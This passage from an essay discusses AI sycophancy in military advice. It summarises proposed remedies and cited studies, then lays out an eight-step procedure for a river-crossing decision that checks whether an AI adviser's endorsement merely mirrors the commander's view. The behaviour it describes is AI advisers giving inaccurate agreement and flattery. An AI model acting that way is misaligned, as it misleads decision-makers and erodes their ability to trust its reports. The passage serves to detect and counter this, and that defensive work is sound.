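Kwik argues that armed forces need user training as well as technical fixes, because developers can never remove sycophancy completely at the design stage. According to the Asser Institute's summary, he proposes making officers aware of the risk and teaching them to avoid language that triggers conformity. He also suggests that developers could train models on language that challenges wrong assumptions and penalise inaccurate agreement. Penalising only inaccurate agreement is a sensible safeguard against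 contrarian advice, but someone has to know which agreement was inaccurate.

These are proposals, and awareness alone may not be enough, since Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed even praise that they knew was empty.

A list of phrases to avoid would also go out of date. Officers taught to avoid "right?" and soften their claims with "maybe?" would now get more agreement from nearly every model Parikh tested. Teaching them to ask the same question in opposite ways and compare the answers would stay useful for longer.

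### A procedure for the river crossing

With a few hours before the crossing, the commander and staff could combine the better-supported remedies with some cheap proposals:

1. The commander writes down a provisional decision, a chance of success and what would change it, and doesn't show this to the adviser. This step is a proposal, and experiments have used it only to measure influence.
2. An aide opens a new session, enters the observations and lists the options without indicating which one the commander prefers. Dubois and colleagues and Parikh tested the effect of such wording on models, though not on military decisions.
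3. The adviser gives its recommendation, its main reason and a chance of success before anyone asks it to be tactful. Isley and colleagues tested this order on moral advice.
4. The aide repeats the question ten times in separate sessions, then ten times with the commander's view included. If eight of the neutral replies recommend waiting and seven of the others recommend crossing, the commander should disregard the endorsement. This is a small version of the method that Jiang and colleagues used on 17 models.
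5. A named officer uses a separate session to build the case against the leading option and picks out the facts that somebody can check tonight. This is a proposal with indirect support from the debate experiments.
6. Engineers measure the ford. Their measurement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that an adviser's candour is of little use to people who have nothing else to go on.
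7. The commander compares the results with the original note and decides. If the decision is to cross, the adviser helps plan it and keeps its remaining doubts in the written plan, in line with Anthropic's principle.
8. The staff records the prompts, the model version, the recommendation and the outcome. One crossing proves almost nothing, but in the earlier example it took about 26 scored cases to tell a 90% adviser from a 70% one, and the staff can't start counting until it keeps the first.
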